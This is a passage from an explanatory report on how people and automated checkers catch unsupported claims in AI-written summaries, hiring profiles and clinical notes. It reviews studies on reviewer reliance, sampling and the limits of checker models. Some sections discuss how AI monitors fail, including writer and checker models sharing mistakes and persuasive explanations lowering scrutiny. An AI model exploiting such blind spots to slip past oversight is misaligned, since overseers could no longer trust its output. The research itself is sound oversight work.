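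"Not covered" can also mean that the source contradicts the claim. Cattan and colleagues illustrate this label with a summary that mentions a woman's death when the article describes a man. Their final labels don't distinguish contradictions from unsupported claims.

Three crowd workers judged each of 3,098 questions. On 74 news summaries, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.72. Earlier annotators, who highlighted faulty words in the collection those summaries came from, had reached 0.35, although the two figures cover different units. The earlier annotators had found no faults in 20 of the 74 summaries, but the crowd workers found faults in 10 of those. Cattan and colleagues judged that seven of the 10 were not fully supported, two were debatable and one was a mistake by the crowd workers. If the earlier annotators were right about the 54 summaries they flagged, they had caught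 54 of 61 faulty ones, or 89%, and the crowd workers found the other seven.

Splitting sentences into questions probably helped, since 27% of the verbs and similar words had both supported and unsupported answers. But the new annotators also received training and personal feedback. The method is also laborious. An average sentence produced 6.3 questions, so a ten-sentence summary would produce 63, which would take a recruiter more than ten minutes at ten seconds each.

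Rewriting a text also makes people consider each detail. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 40 people corrected 150 Chinese answers written by language models. They found more errors, and agreed more, than annotators who had marked faulty words in the same answers. However, they could use Google or GPT-4o, while the earlier annotators had only Wikipedia, so better tools may explain part of the gain. Each answer took about four minutes. The task was to correct factual errors without a given source, and someone who corrects "she lives alone" hasn't necessarily noticed that the record never mentioned her living situation.

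### Tracing a claim back through the drafts

Many AI tools write in stages, and an error can enter at any of them. Suppose that Ms L.'s hiring tool makes notes on her CV and her cover letter, combines the notes into a profile, and writes the summary from the profile. VeriTrail, the checking method that Metropolitansky and Larson developed, would work backwards through those texts:

1. A language model splits the claim into two parts, that Ms L. took time out between 2021 and 2023 and that she did so to raise her children.
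2. The software numbers the sentences of the profile, and the model picks the numbers of any that bear on the claim. The profile says "career break 2021–2023 to raise children", so the verdict is "fully supported".
3. The software moves to the notes behind the profile. They say only that Ms L. lists no job between June 2021 and March 2023, so the verdict becomes "not fully supported".
4. Depending on its settings, the software either stops there or goes on to the CV and the letter. They don't mention children, and the verdict stands.

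The profile was the last text to support the claim, so the software reports that the error probably arose when the tool combined its notes. Unlike a bare verdict of "unsupported", this shows a colleague where to look. They can compare the profile with the notes and see that only the profile mentions children.

The numbering also prevents invented quotations. The model returns sentence numbers and a summary of those sentences, but the software copies the sentences from the text and discards any number that doesn't exist. This is useful because *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that models without special training struggled to copy evidence faithfully from long texts. A reviewer who trusts a made-up quotation is worse off than one who has no quotation, though even a genuine quotation may not support the claim.

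Whoever sets up the software must decide how many searches in a row have to fail before it flags a claim. On answers about the news, stopping after one failed search caught 90% of the claims that were not fully supported but wrongly flagged 24% of those that were. Stopping after three wrongly flagged only 3% but caught only 56%. Stopping early can miss support that the notes left out, while each further search gives the model another chance to mistake something irrelevant for support. These rates come from GPT-4o, an old model, and count contradicted claims together with unsupported ones.

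Metropolitansky and Larson argue that reading a few selected sentences takes people much less effort than reading whole passages. This is surely true for supported claims, but they didn't test whether reviewers who see the trail catch more faults.

### Bringing the evidence to the reviewer

A simpler tool, as in *LAQuer* (2025), lets reviewers select any words in an output and see the matching source passage. If that passage supports the claim, the reviewer can stop searching. But if a recruiter selected the unsupported words "to raise her children", the tool could show only the nearest passage, perhaps the dates of Ms L.'s two jobs, or nothing. The recruiter would then have to trust that the source contained no better match.

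*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web search results help people judge the accuracy of AI answers to general questions. The 560 participants each rated nine answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Some saw no search results, some saw three fixed results beside each answer, and some had to run their own search and upload a screenshot of it. The table gives the average ratings.

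| | Sound answers | Subtly false answers | Plainly false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Fixed search results and participants' own searches both lowered ratings of false answers, but only participants' own searches also raised ratings of sound ones. The gap in ratings between sound and subtly false answers was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 after participants searched for themselves. Participants still rated subtly false answers above the midpoint of the scale, so they would probably have accepted many of them.

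People who ran their own searches also became more confident in their ratings, especially of sound answers. Both search groups had a lower opinion of the model that had written the answers, which may discourage companies from offering a search feature.

About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, so participants could usually compare a false answer with a correct one, but Ms L.'s recruiter couldn't. Even if a web search turned up a family photograph suggesting that the sentence is true, the application still wouldn't support it. The experiment also required participants to search. In Ding and colleagues' study of citations, where checking was optional, participants checked the web addresses for just under 10% of answers.

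### Warnings and traffic lights

A general warning doesn't shorten the search for unsupported claims. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of the search experiment, showed 419 people 18 answers each. Half the people saw a notice on every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. The notice lowered ratings of false answers but had no significant effect on ratings of sound ones.

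This is better than blanket suspicion, which would have lowered both. But the effect was small. The notice affected some kinds of answer more than others, and that difference accounted for only about 1% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. Participants had no source to consult, so the notice could only prompt them to think harder about what they already knew. That may be enough to make someone doubt a strange claim about the planets, but it wouldn't reveal whether Mrs K. had told her doctor that she never smoked. Like the search experiment, this one used false answers, not claims missing from a given source.

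A warning about a particular case may be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested one in a trial of 72 physicians with training in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families.

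Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, scores on each would have risen by about 15 points. In Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial, flawed advice lowered the six-case average by 14.0 points. The cues might therefore recover roughly half of such a loss, though the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

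The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. It also scored physicians' reasoning, not whether they spotted the errors, and the errors were bad medical advice. To flag unsupported claims, the rating models would have to compare each sentence with the source. If they rated sentences only on how right they sounded, all three might give "to raise her children" a green light, and a recruiter who saw green might check less than one who saw no light. An average score can't show how often a wrong green light did harm.

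### When an explanation persuades

The danger is clearer with written explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three short articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each detail, and a third saw a language model's explanation but not the article.

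The published figures are for accuracy and for acceptance, the share of answers that people marked as correct. With a share p of answers wrong, the hit rate is

h = ½ × (1 + (accuracy − acceptance) / p)

and the false alarm rate follows from it. The last two columns of the table give sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c), which is higher for more lenient reviewers. They are rough, since they come from group averages.

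| Aid | Seconds per answer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |

People with explanations were the fastest, but missed well over half of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was still 80.8%, because they accepted nearly all the correct answers. This was not significantly different from the 85.7% accuracy of people with the whole article. On these figures, explanations mainly made people much more lenient and hardly affected their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

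The retrieved passages had the opposite effect, leading people to reject more of both the wrong answers and the correct ones, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. For someone looking for unsupported claims, wrongly rejecting a claim is better than wrongly accepting one, provided they can check the full document when in doubt.

Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they actually prompted the model to justify every answer. This made the explanations unfairly persuasive. A model told to look for faults might mislead participants far less. Some wrong answers contradicted the source, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland, while others, such as an invented recommendation to restrict hunting permits, look more like unsupported additions. The aids differed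 more on lists and summaries, where such additions can go unnoticed, than on simple facts.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with links to sources. Its 308 participants answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly 21.8% of the time if they saw only its answer, 17.2% with an explanation, 31.8% with sources, and 23.1% with both. Adding an explanation therefore removed most of the benefit of the sources.

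Participants clicked on a source in only 22–28% of cases. If sources helped only when participants clicked, accuracy in those cases must have risen by about 36 percentage points to produce the overall gain of 10 points. That's plausible because the links were real and relevant, and it suggests that getting people to open a source matters more than listing it.

Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million of the continent's 430 million, or about half. However, an explanation of Ms L.'s career break could be consistent and still have no source.

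Experts can also be misled by a model's wrong answers, even when those answers cite sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's answers, which cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. The physicians also rated whether each cited source supported the model's answer, so they had a reason to look at the sources.

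A fact-checking experiment gave a more encouraging result. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI verdict on each of eight claims, with two evidence texts they could open in the same window. Participants found the evidence more useful than anything else on the screen, though they used it less when they also had a written explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the experiment, reports that 64% of participants opened both texts for every claim and only three people opened none. Explanations did not make people rely more on wrong verdicts, and some participants used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

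Some of the difference from Kim and colleagues' results is probably because people could reveal the text with a click instead of visiting another website. The question people were asked may also matter. Warren and colleagues asked participants to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. In early trials they had asked only whether the claim was true, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. They changed the question because they wanted to study how people used the AI, but an employer might prefer reviewers to read the evidence and ignore the AI. Asking a recruiter "Where does the application say this?" could help more than asking whether the summary seems reliable.

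Making people more sceptical of an AI does not always make them better at deciding when to rely on it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites measures, such as making people think before they see the AI's answer, that reduced over-reliance without improving those decisions. It also reviews earlier studies in which explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers.

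### What the highlighter leaves out

Highlights can mislead in a similar way. In an experiment in *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether models had answered maths and reading questions correctly. Some saw answers with the facts taken from the question highlighted. Highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds and raised the share of correct answers that students accepted from 79% to 84%, but the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 72% to 55%. A model may copy a fact accurately and then use it in a bad calculation, but students seem to have taken the highlights as a sign that the answer was sound.

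By these figures, highlights would improve overall accuracy whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. Most AI tools would meet that condition, and *HoT* presents the improvement as a practical benefit. But highlights would poorly serve a reviewer looking for rare errors, because the gain comes entirely from accepting more correct answers.

Other software highlights the parts of an answer about which a model is uncertain. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes one such method and warns that users may assume someone has checked the rest. This kind of uncertainty is lowest when a model would repeat the same false claim every time. For example, if a hiring tool always attributed a woman's career gap to children, the sentence about Ms L. could stay unmarked. The warning is reasonable, but *SpanUQ* did not test it on users.

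Whether such neglect outweighs the help depends on how much the software catches. Suppose it marks a share t of the unsupported sentences, the recruiter accepts every correct mark, and the recruiter catches a share u of those left unmarked. The combined hit rate is

t + (1 − t)u

A recruiter who catches 60% of unsupported sentences unaided would catch 80% with software that marks half of them, if they kept reading the unmarked text just as carefully. If they stopped reading it, they would catch only 50%, fewer than without the software. With software that marks 70%, they would catch more than they do unaided even if they ignored the unmarked text, but they would miss the same kinds of sentence every time.

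The Laval University annotator's work on the basketball reports suggests that people don't always accept correct marks, either. To measure both problems, an employer could plant unsupported claims in a test, have the software mark only some of them, and compare how many marked and unmarked claims the recruiters catch.

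## Can human review keep pace with the volume of AI output?

Suppose a group of clinics uses AI to write visit summaries and replies to patients, which together contain 10,000 claims a day. If a reviewer needs two minutes to check a claim against the patient's record, checking them all takes 20,000 minutes, or 333 hours. If each reviewer checks claims for six hours per working day, the clinics would need 56 full-time reviewers.

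The two-minute figure is a guess. If every claim had a link to the right passage, each might take 20 seconds to check, and the total would fall to 56 hours. Checking a claim could take much longer than two minutes if the reviewer has to search a 60-page record, and unsupported claims are the most likely to require that.

### Do AI drafts save clinicians time?

The best measurements of reviewing time come from replies to patients' messages. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), Mandal and colleagues analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York, where an AI tool drafted a reply to every message. Staff started from the draft in 19.4% of cases. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives a median time of 331 seconds for replies that began with a draft and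 355 seconds for those written from scratch, a saving of about 7%.

Staff passed over about four drafts for every one they used, so spending six seconds looking at each unused draft would cancel the 24-second saving. The tool also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

The time saved also leaves little room for careful checking. If checking each claim takes two minutes, a reply with three claims would need six minutes, longer than writing a reply from scratch. A clinician who knows the patient can check faster, but a fast review may also mean that the clinician skipped the check, and the study didn't measure how many errors got through.

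Earlier trials found no time savings from AI-drafted replies. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, found that access to drafts was associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports no change in reading or writing time, although staff felt less burdened and less exhausted.

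Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves. This is plausible, but the underlying study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), did not time any physicians. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations, set aside 144,000 for training, and tested models on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. Software compared each AI draft with a clinician's own reply and counted what the clinician would have to delete and add to turn the draft into that reply.

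By that measure, the best drafts would reduce editing by 25–26%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drafts, for example, covered 43% of the content of the clinicians' replies, but clinicians would have to delete about 80% of the text. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, the reduction was only 24%, so much of the editing seems to come from differences in judgment and style between people. The 146,000 conversations are of little use for estimating how long it takes to find an unsupported claim.

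### Checking a random sample

An organisation that can't check every claim can check a random sample. If 1% of claims are faulty, the probability that a random sample of 299 contains no faulty ones is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if a reviewer checks 299 random claims and finds no faults, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the claims are faulty. At two minutes per claim, checking the sample takes about ten hours, compared with 333 hours for a full set of 10,000 claims. The sample can stay the same size even if the AI tools produce ten times as many claims.

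The calculation assumes that the reviewer misses nothing. If a fraction p of claims are faulty and the reviewer catches a fraction h of the faults, the probability of finding none in n claims is (1 − hp)ⁿ. For a reviewer who catches only half of the faults, a clean sample of 299 gives 78% confidence, instead of 95%, that fewer than 1% of claims are faulty. At 95% confidence, the sample shows only that fewer than 2% are faulty.

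| Reviewer's hit rate | What a clean sample of 299 shows, with 95% confidence | Clean sample needed to show "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Under 1.0% faulty | 299 |
| 80% | Under 1.2% | 373 |
| 50% | Under 2.0% | 598 |
| 30% | Under 3.3% | 998 |

The last row is realistic, since the original RAGTruth annotators caught at most 32% of faulty passages. A clean sample can't show which row applies, because a reviewer who misses every unsupported claim will also report 299 sound claims. The clinics would have to measure separately how often their reviewers catch unsupported claims, for instance by planting some and counting how many are found.

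Samples are better at revealing change. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) imagine a credit advice chatbot whose hallucination rate rises from 4% to 9% after its operator rebuilds the document index. A sample of 299 claims would contain about 12 faulty claims before the change and 27 after it. A reviewer who catches half would find about 6 and then 13, and would probably still notice that something had gone wrong. For systems that act too fast for a person to approve each step, Paul and Nandy propose reviewing a sample large enough to detect a given deviation at a given confidence. They would also monitor whether reviewers keep up with their queue, but none of their seven oversight criteria covers how many faults the reviewers catch.

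Sampling gives almost no protection to the person affected by a particular faulty claim. When the clinics check 299 of 10,000 claims, "she has no drug allergies" in Mrs K.'s summary has a 3% chance of being checked, and a 1.5% chance of being caught if the reviewer misses half the faults. A fault rate under 1% could also still mean almost 100 faulty claims a day. Checking every claim protects people better, but a lawyer's article on Mondaq describes it as the most expensive and slowest type of control.

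A low overall rate of unsupported claims can also hide a fault that affects one group. Suppose 1% of a hiring tool's claims explain gaps in applicants' careers, and half of these explanations have no source. The unsupported explanations would add only half a percentage point to the overall rate. A reviewer who sampled the career-gap explanations separately would probably find the problem within a few checks.

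### Letting software choose what people check

Instead of choosing claims at random, the clinics could have an automated checker compare all 10,000 with the records and send people only the doubtful ones. Suppose 100 of the claims are faulty, and the checker flags 85% of the faulty claims (its *recall*) and 5% of the sound ones. People would then review 580 claims, of which 85 are faulty and 495 are sound. If they catch 80% of the faulty claims they see, they would catch 68 of the original 100.

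| Method | Claims people check | Hours | Faulty claims caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 10,000 | 333 | 80 |
| Random sample | 299 | 10 | 2 |
| Automated filter | 580 | 19 | 68 |

Full review catches 12 more faults than the filter but takes 314 more hours, or about 26 hours for each extra fault. The table probably overstates how many faults full review would catch, because people tend to miss more when faults are rare, and only 1% of all the claims are faulty, compared with 15% of the flagged ones. If reviewers' hit rate in full review fell below 68%, the filter would catch more faults as well as save time.

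Highlighting might lead reviewers to neglect unmarked text, and a filter makes this certain because nobody reads the 9,420 claims that pass, 15 of which are faulty. Those 15 are also hard to study. A random sample of 299 passed claims would contain half a faulty claim on average, and finding none would show only that fewer than about 94 of the 9,420 were faulty.

### How well current checkers perform

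Checkers don't yet reach 85% recall with 5% false alarms on mixed material. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) ran their company's checker on 29,320 claims from 11 collections, including RAGTruth. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, level with the best published system. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported or contradicted claims it flags.

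The checker combines three language models. Two are fast and cheap, and each accepted about 89% of the supported claims and flagged about 67% of the unsupported ones. In the clinics, a filter with those rates would send reviewers 1,156 claims. Checking them would take 39 hours, twice as long as in the worked example, and reviewers would catch 54 of the 100 faulty claims, 14 fewer than in that example.

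A checker's performance also depends heavily on the material. Hobbs and Hinson's checker scored about 90% on some collections but 60% on a collection of expert questions, where no other leading system scored above 61%. On long news articles, it scored 76% and its main rivals scored 64–68%. Some of the recorded errors may be correct verdicts, though, because human labelers miss faults. When models disputed human labels, Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators often sided with the models.

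Checkers do much worse on difficult cases. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) chose 750 summaries from groups on which popular checkers often disagreed, and had people with relevant expertise label them. The best checker's balanced accuracy was 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. For nine of the 13 checkers whose errors they analysed, over 70% of the errors were harmful hallucinations that the checker had missed.

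In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) improved on this by showing a model nine other summaries of the same article, with human annotations of their faults. The model then caught 322 of 396 faulty summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones (13%). The method suits an organisation that produces many outputs from one document. It would help less with patients' records, because each record needs its own summary and would need its own annotated examples.

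These results combine the two kinds of fault, but Demir and Canbaz (2026) separate them in *When Citations Mislead?*, a study of legal claims. They gave seven models court opinions and 3,396 short claims about them. Some claims contradicted the opinion, and others added something it didn't contain, such as a precedent the court never cited, an argument it never discussed or a plausible filing date. The best models reached 97% accuracy overall, but the seven models together accepted 15.4% of the unsupported claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted ones. Invented but plausible citations caused the largest drop in performance.

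A language model wrote those claims on request, so the rates may differ for errors that models make without being asked to. But the ranking is the reverse of what the small RAGTruth detectors showed. Those detectors measured resemblance to the source, and an invented procedural detail in the court's own vocabulary may resemble it closely.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports the most encouraging figures. One annotator found 46 unsupported claims in a sample of 101. Gemini 3 Flash had flagged all 46 and GPT-5.2 all but one, with only a few false alarms. But Gemini had passed only about 50 of the sampled claims, and finding no unsupported claims among 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. At that rate, more than 500 of the 9,420 claims passed in the clinics would be unsupported. The result shows that Gemini's flags were mostly right, but it is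 weak evidence that Gemini misses almost nothing.

Some published scores are inflated or misleading because of how researchers decided which answers were faulty. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested *perplexity*, a detection method based on how improbable a model's words are according to its own probabilities. In one test, perplexity scored 0.85 when answers counted as faulty if they had few words in common with a reference answer, but only 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, when a language model judged correctness instead. That test covered false answers, not unsupported ones. Valjakka and colleagues similarly found that automated labeling that treats any departure from a reference as a fault produces mostly false positives when the aim is to find false answers.

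The checker also needs the right documents. According to *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), general-purpose AI judges usually see the user's prompt and the answer, and sometimes a rubric or a reference answer. Without Mrs K.'s record, a judge can assess whether "she has never smoked" sounds plausible but not whether the record supports it.

### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

The 85% recall in the worked example depends on the checker being able to recognise this writer's faults. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 faulty claims come from assumptions built into both models, such as that a woman with a career gap was raising children, and that the checker flags only a quarter of those. If it still flags 85% of the other 60, it flags 51 + 10 = 61 faulty claims in total, and people catch 49 instead of 68. Their queue shrinks only from 580 claims to 556, so they would have little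 reason to suspect a problem.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or when both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Using a checking model from another developer should therefore help, but that benefit may shrink as both models improve.

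Adding a second checker may help little for the same reason. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models that answer set questions with probabilities instead of writing text. On grading tasks, the two kinds got many of the same cases wrong, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other brought only small gains. Hobbs and Hinson cite a contrasting result in which the two kinds checked 495 claims against documents with about equal accuracy but made different errors.

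The most important figure here is the share of a writer's unsupported claims that a checker wrongly passes, and none of this research measures it. That share could be small, because the checker has the source and a narrower question to answer. In Wang and Song's experiment, only one of three models filled in people's occupations from memory when the text didn't give them. Still, that result is a reason to measure what share of the writer's own unsupported claims the checker catches, instead of relying on a leaderboard score.

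### Critics and debates

A checker can also write the reviewer a critique describing what looks wrong. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that these critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. But AI critics sometimes invent flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues found that people working with an AI critic caught about as many errors in computer code as the critic alone, and reported fewer invented errors.

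In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories without giving them the stories to read. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

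These experiments used models that are now old, and none counted unsupported claims separately. Critiques probably help less with unsupported claims than with contradictions. A critic can quote the penicillin entry to show that "no drug allergies" is wrong, but it can only report that it found no support for "never smoked".

Debate may be better suited to missing support, because a model defending a claim has to quote a passage, which the reviewer can check in seconds. If the model can't quote one, how much that means depends on how thoroughly it searched. If 1% of claims are unsupported and the defender overlooks existing support 1% of the time, a claim without a quotation has a 50% chance of being unsupported. That would be a much better reason to search the record than most flags give. Reading the debates would still use up some of the time saved, so it would make sense to hold them only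 for doubtful claims.

### Code review and tests for text

Software companies have faced a rapid rise in AI output. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company that aimed to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly *pull requests* (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly.

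Human review didn't keep pace with the total number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

If these shares cover the same period as the rise in volume, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to 99 for every 100 pull requests in the original volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar trend across 224 organisations that publish AI code, with less human review where there are more signs of automation.

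The steady reversal rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that automated review catches as much as human reviewers did. He and colleagues point out that many defects, incidents and later maintenance problems don't show up in the reversal rate. The study also measured code defects in general, which aren't closely comparable to unsupported claims.

Programmers can use automatic tests, which run code and compare the result with the expected one. Partly similar checks exist for some faults in text. A program can look up a case in a legal database, search an opinion for quoted words like those in *Brooks*, or trace numbers to their source. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, 51 of the 52 claims accepted by both a rule-based checker and a language model were traceable. But the checker's strict version certified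 only about a third of all traceable claims, so its failure to certify a claim was weak evidence that the claim was untraceable.

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tests more features of a text by requiring a model to declare the evidence, names, numbers and type of claim behind what it writes. A program then checks these declarations against a fixed list of permitted values. Before any repair, 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's claims failed. Gupta explains that this is not a hallucination rate, because a claim can fail over a wrong label and the program doesn't verify every fact in the prose. When the three models could repair failed claims, a larger share passed, but two of the models ended up with fewer verified claims per text.

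The claim "She has never smoked" contains no number, quotation or case name to check. The clinics could require the model to attach a passage to every claim, and a program could reject any claim whose passage is missing or invented. A reader or another model would still have to decide whether a real passage supports the claim. Errors in text are also harder to notice than a software crash, because a false smoking history can stay in a record for years without causing any visible failure.

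### How far can review grow?

Human work doesn't have to grow in proportion to AI output. If the software showed reviewers the relevant passages and they could settle each flag in 30 seconds, the 580 flagged claims would take less than five hours. The clinics could also have people review only the claims that could do harm, such as those about allergies and doses. Organizations also have some control over how much the AI writes. The New York tool drafted replies to five times as many messages as staff answered, so predicting which messages needed an answer could have eliminated most of the drafts without any loss.

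Those who believe review can scale can also fairly ask how accurate the work was without AI. A Mondaq contributor points out that nobody knows how often, before AI, lawyers cited cases they hadn't fully read, or how error rates with AI compare with the earlier ones. Even if reviewers miss a third of the errors in AI-drafted medical records, those records might still be more accurate than the ones tired doctors typed themselves.

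The opposing argument is that filtering reduces the work at a given volume but doesn't stop it from growing. If the clinics produce 100,000 claims a day instead of 10,000, the same filter sends reviewers 5,800. Even with no false alarms, it would send them 850 faulty claims, more than the entire original queue. To keep the queue at 580, the writing model would have to make a tenth as many faults per claim, and the checker's false alarm rate would also have to fall from 5% to 0.5%.

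Recent models don't show steady progress of that kind. Hobbs and Hinson cite a summarisation leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026. GPT-4.1, released 18 months earlier, had a rate of 5.6%. Checkers may improve faster, but an organisation can't safely cut false alarms by making its checker more lenient, because that would also let more faults through.

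Human reviewers can't check every claim after a tenfold rise in output unless staffing also rises or each check becomes far quicker. They can keep pace by checking only selected claims, if the organisation is willing to let software pass the rest. That may be acceptable for a hiring tool with two-page applications, where a second check of the passed claims is quick. It is much riskier for summaries of long medical records, because when a search finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the record has no such entry or the search missed it.
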